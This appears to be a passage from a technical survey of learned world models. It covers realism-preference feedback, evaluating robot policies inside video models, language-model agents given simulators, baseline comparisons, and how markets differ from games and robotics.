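New data can be expensive or dangerous to collect, so *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people which of two simulated events is more realistic. The question has to be about realism because someone who judges only success may prefer an impossible route, such as one where a simulated robot walks through a wall and reaches the exit of a maze in three steps instead of seven.

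The method treats the model's own probabilities as a prediction of what the person will say. Suppose that when the robot moves towards a wall, the model gives a probability of 0.3 to passing through it and 0.1 to stopping. The predicted chance that a person finds stopping more realistic is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%.

If the person chooses stopping, training adjusts the model to raise that number. With RENEW, people mostly answer questions about situations where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ, so they don't waste answers on events the model already predicts well.

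In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of answers about evenly chosen situations raised it to 93.2%. A model learned from scratch this way needed about a million answers to reach an accuracy comparable to what a thousand observed moves provide.

The answers came from a program that knew the true rules, so the method still has to be tested with real people. The study measured prediction accuracy, not the returns of agents that plan with the repaired model. A more accurate model should help, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that it can still rank policies in the wrong order. People are also better at spotting impossible events than wrong frequencies. A machine that keeps running and one that breaks down both look realistic, so nobody could learn that the true breakdown rate is 5% by comparing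 the two clips.

### Testing robot policies in video models

Testing a robot is slow because someone has to reset the scene after each attempt, so many researchers want to test policies inside a video model instead. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines the goal as agreement between success rates in the model and in reality, measured by their correlation across policies.

Some reported correlations are very high. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over 90 sessions each and found a correlation of 0.98 with real success rates. *ProWorld* (2026) found 0.95 for three policies on four tasks, and *PlayWorld* (2026) found 0.88 with 20 real attempts per policy. *RoboScape* (2025) compared versions of one policy saved at different stages of training and found a correlation of 0.95 with a conventional simulator, while two rival video models did poorly.

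A model can overstate success rates even when its predictions correlate highly with real results. If it overstated every policy's success rate by 20 points, the correlation would still be perfect. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested tended to make tasks easier than they really were, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each policy made only five real attempts at each task.

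*DreamTrue* (2026) measures the bias more precisely, using a conventional simulator as the reference. It compares success rates in 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty, and fits a straight line to each video model's results.

| True success rate | Predicted by the baseline model | Predicted by DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 80% | 82% | 82% |

The baseline overestimated weak policies the most, because it often showed a successful grasp where the robot had missed. DreamTrue's average error was 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the baseline, and its errors were nearly balanced between overestimates and underestimates.

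Someone who only wants to choose the best policy needs an accurate ranking more than accurate success rates. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their video model preserved the ranking of policies even though it was poor at showing realistic contact with objects. Some studies also measure *rank violation*, which *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes as counting wrongly ordered pairs of policies and giving more weight to pairs that differ more in real success.

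Learned models can rank policies in the wrong order. Video models build each image by refining it over several steps, and using fewer steps saves time. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models limited to two steps ranked the Octo policy above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on real robots. Models trained to make their internal representations more predictable over time ranked the two correctly.

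The tests in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* and *DreamTrue* may make video models look more trustworthy than they are, because they give the video model a ready-made sequence of the policy's actions. The policy therefore can't react to errors in the video. If the sequence comes from a real attempt, it can also reveal what happened. For example, a robot that reaches for a cup a second time has probably dropped it. ProWorld avoids both problems by letting the policy choose each action in response to the generated video.

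The policies in these tests also mostly learned outside the video model, so they had not been selected for exploiting its errors. Kieto's policies learned inside the model, and their simulated scores stopped being informative. A correlation of 0.98 among independently trained policies is good evidence for using the model to compare similar policies, but weaker evidence for training a new one in it.

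Training an agent inside a learned model can still improve its real performance. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a policy trained by imitation succeeded in 43.4% of real attempts, averaged over four tasks. Further training with feedback from a world model raised this to 75.1%. Both rates come from real attempts, so any optimism in the world model's predictions does not inflate the measured improvement.

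### Language-model agents with a simulator

Agents built on language models can also simulate an action before taking it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) offered a simulator to nine models that handle both text and images. The tasks included grid puzzles, indoor navigation and moving objects with a robot arm. For these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

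Most models still did worse on average with the simulator than without it, except those in the GPT-5 family. Errors in the world model can't explain the worse results. Qian and colleagues found that some agents used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and that agents often misused its predictions when they did use it. They also tested a learned video model on questions about images, and it brought only marginal gains. The agents in the study are no longer the newest, and the GPT-5 results suggest that stronger agents may use a simulator better.

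Other results are more favourable. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes web agents that propose several actions, predict each action's result in words and choose the action with the best predicted result. One of them, SimuRA, consistently completed more web tasks than an agent that planned without simulating results.

These studies compare success with and without a simulator, so developers can use them to decide whether to include one. Researchers could also measure optimism by recording, before each agent acts, its estimate of the plan's chance of success, and comparing these estimates with how often such plans succeed.

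### What plays the part of equal weighting?

The 1/N rule uses no data, so its closest equivalent is a random policy. A random policy is a much weaker benchmark, though, because a robot that moves at random achieves almost nothing, while an equal split is often close to the best portfolio.

A more useful benchmark is *imitation*, which copies the policy that collected the data without predicting the results of its actions. Its performance depends on how well that policy plays. In Ha and Schmidhuber's game the data came from random play, so imitation would score about 210, and their best agent survived five times as long. Some of Kieto's first data came from the same policy that served as the opponent. When that policy plays against itself, it wins every game from the favoured side, the only side from which Kieto's policy ever won. A perfect copy would therefore have won all of those games,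 whereas the policy trained in the world model won 70%. Real copies are imperfect, but a developer who only wanted to win should have tried imitation first.

Spieler and Behnke directly compared a planner with a policy that learns to copy its actions, testing each separately. Both are part of BMPC, one of their agents, which collects data by planning with a world model.

| Tasks | Imitation | Planning with the model |
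|---|---|---|
| Eight robot-arm tasks (success rate) | 83% | 58% |
| Eight humanoid tasks (average score) | 428 | 769 |

Imitation did better than planning on the robot arm but worse on seven of the eight humanoid tasks. The robot-arm result is weaker than it looks because it comes from three training runs per task, with 20 successes out of 24 for imitation and 14 for planning. The imitation policy's performance also depends partly on the world model, since the planner used that model to choose the actions the policy copied. The real-robot result in *Achieve What You Imagined* is clearer evidence against imitation, where it reached 43.4% compared with 75.1%.

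Another alternative is model-free learning, such as Q-learning, which doesn't use a world model. Comparing an agent with a model-free one shows whether the world model is worth having, although model-free learning isn't a naive rule, because it also relies on noisy estimates. Spieler and Behnke compared SAC+AE, a model-free method, with their own agent and PlaNet, an older planning agent. All three learned from images.

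| Task | Model-free | PlaNet | Dream-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 7 | 7 | 147 |
| Running (cheetah) | 495 | 535 | 836 |
| Hopping | 86 | 1 | 298 |
| Running (two-legged walker) | 453 | 228 | 632 |

The model-free method beat PlaNet on two of the four tasks but lost to Dream-MPC on all four. PlaNet evaluates its world model 120,000 times per action, compared with 75 times for Dream-MPC. These results fit the idea that more optimisation finds more of a model's errors, but they don't isolate the effect of optimisation, because Dream-MPC also starts from a learned policy and estimates what happens after its plan ends.

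### How markets differ

Agents in a game or a robot's workspace have much stronger signals than investors, because the current situation and the agent's action usually determine most of what happens next. Noise is therefore less of a problem, and more of the errors come from rare situations and models of the wrong form, which more data of the same kind may not fix. These agents also have to predict many steps ahead, so small errors can grow, while an investor who rebalances every month needs to forecast only the next month.

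Investors also can't run many experiments, because they have only one market history and can't replay 2008 with different portfolio weights. Kieto's system played about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy, and 600 further games narrowed the estimate of the final win rate to between 66% and 74%. By contrast, even forty years of monthly returns may not be enough to tell a mediocre investment rule from an excellent one.

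Where tests are easy to run, a developer can discover a shortfall within days and go back to the simpler policy, whereas an investor may never find out. Robots fall somewhere in between. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says that a robot can improve through real experience only if exploring and resetting the scene are practical. Unlike robots, investors also see how the choices they didn't make would have turned out.

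The environments also react differently. The laws of physics stay the same when a robot learns to use them, even though its actions change what happens next. A small investor's trades hardly move prices, but other investors can discover the same signal and compete away some of its profits. McLean and Pontiff attribute part of the fall in returns after signals are published to this competition.

Kieto's opponent never changed its strategy, which made old games a reliable guide to new ones. Data from old games would go out of date against an opponent that learned from its defeats, and retraining the model would help only until the opponent adapted again. AI agents that trade, negotiate or compete with people face the same problem, so success against a fixed opponent or in a fixed workspace is weak evidence of how well they would do in those settings.
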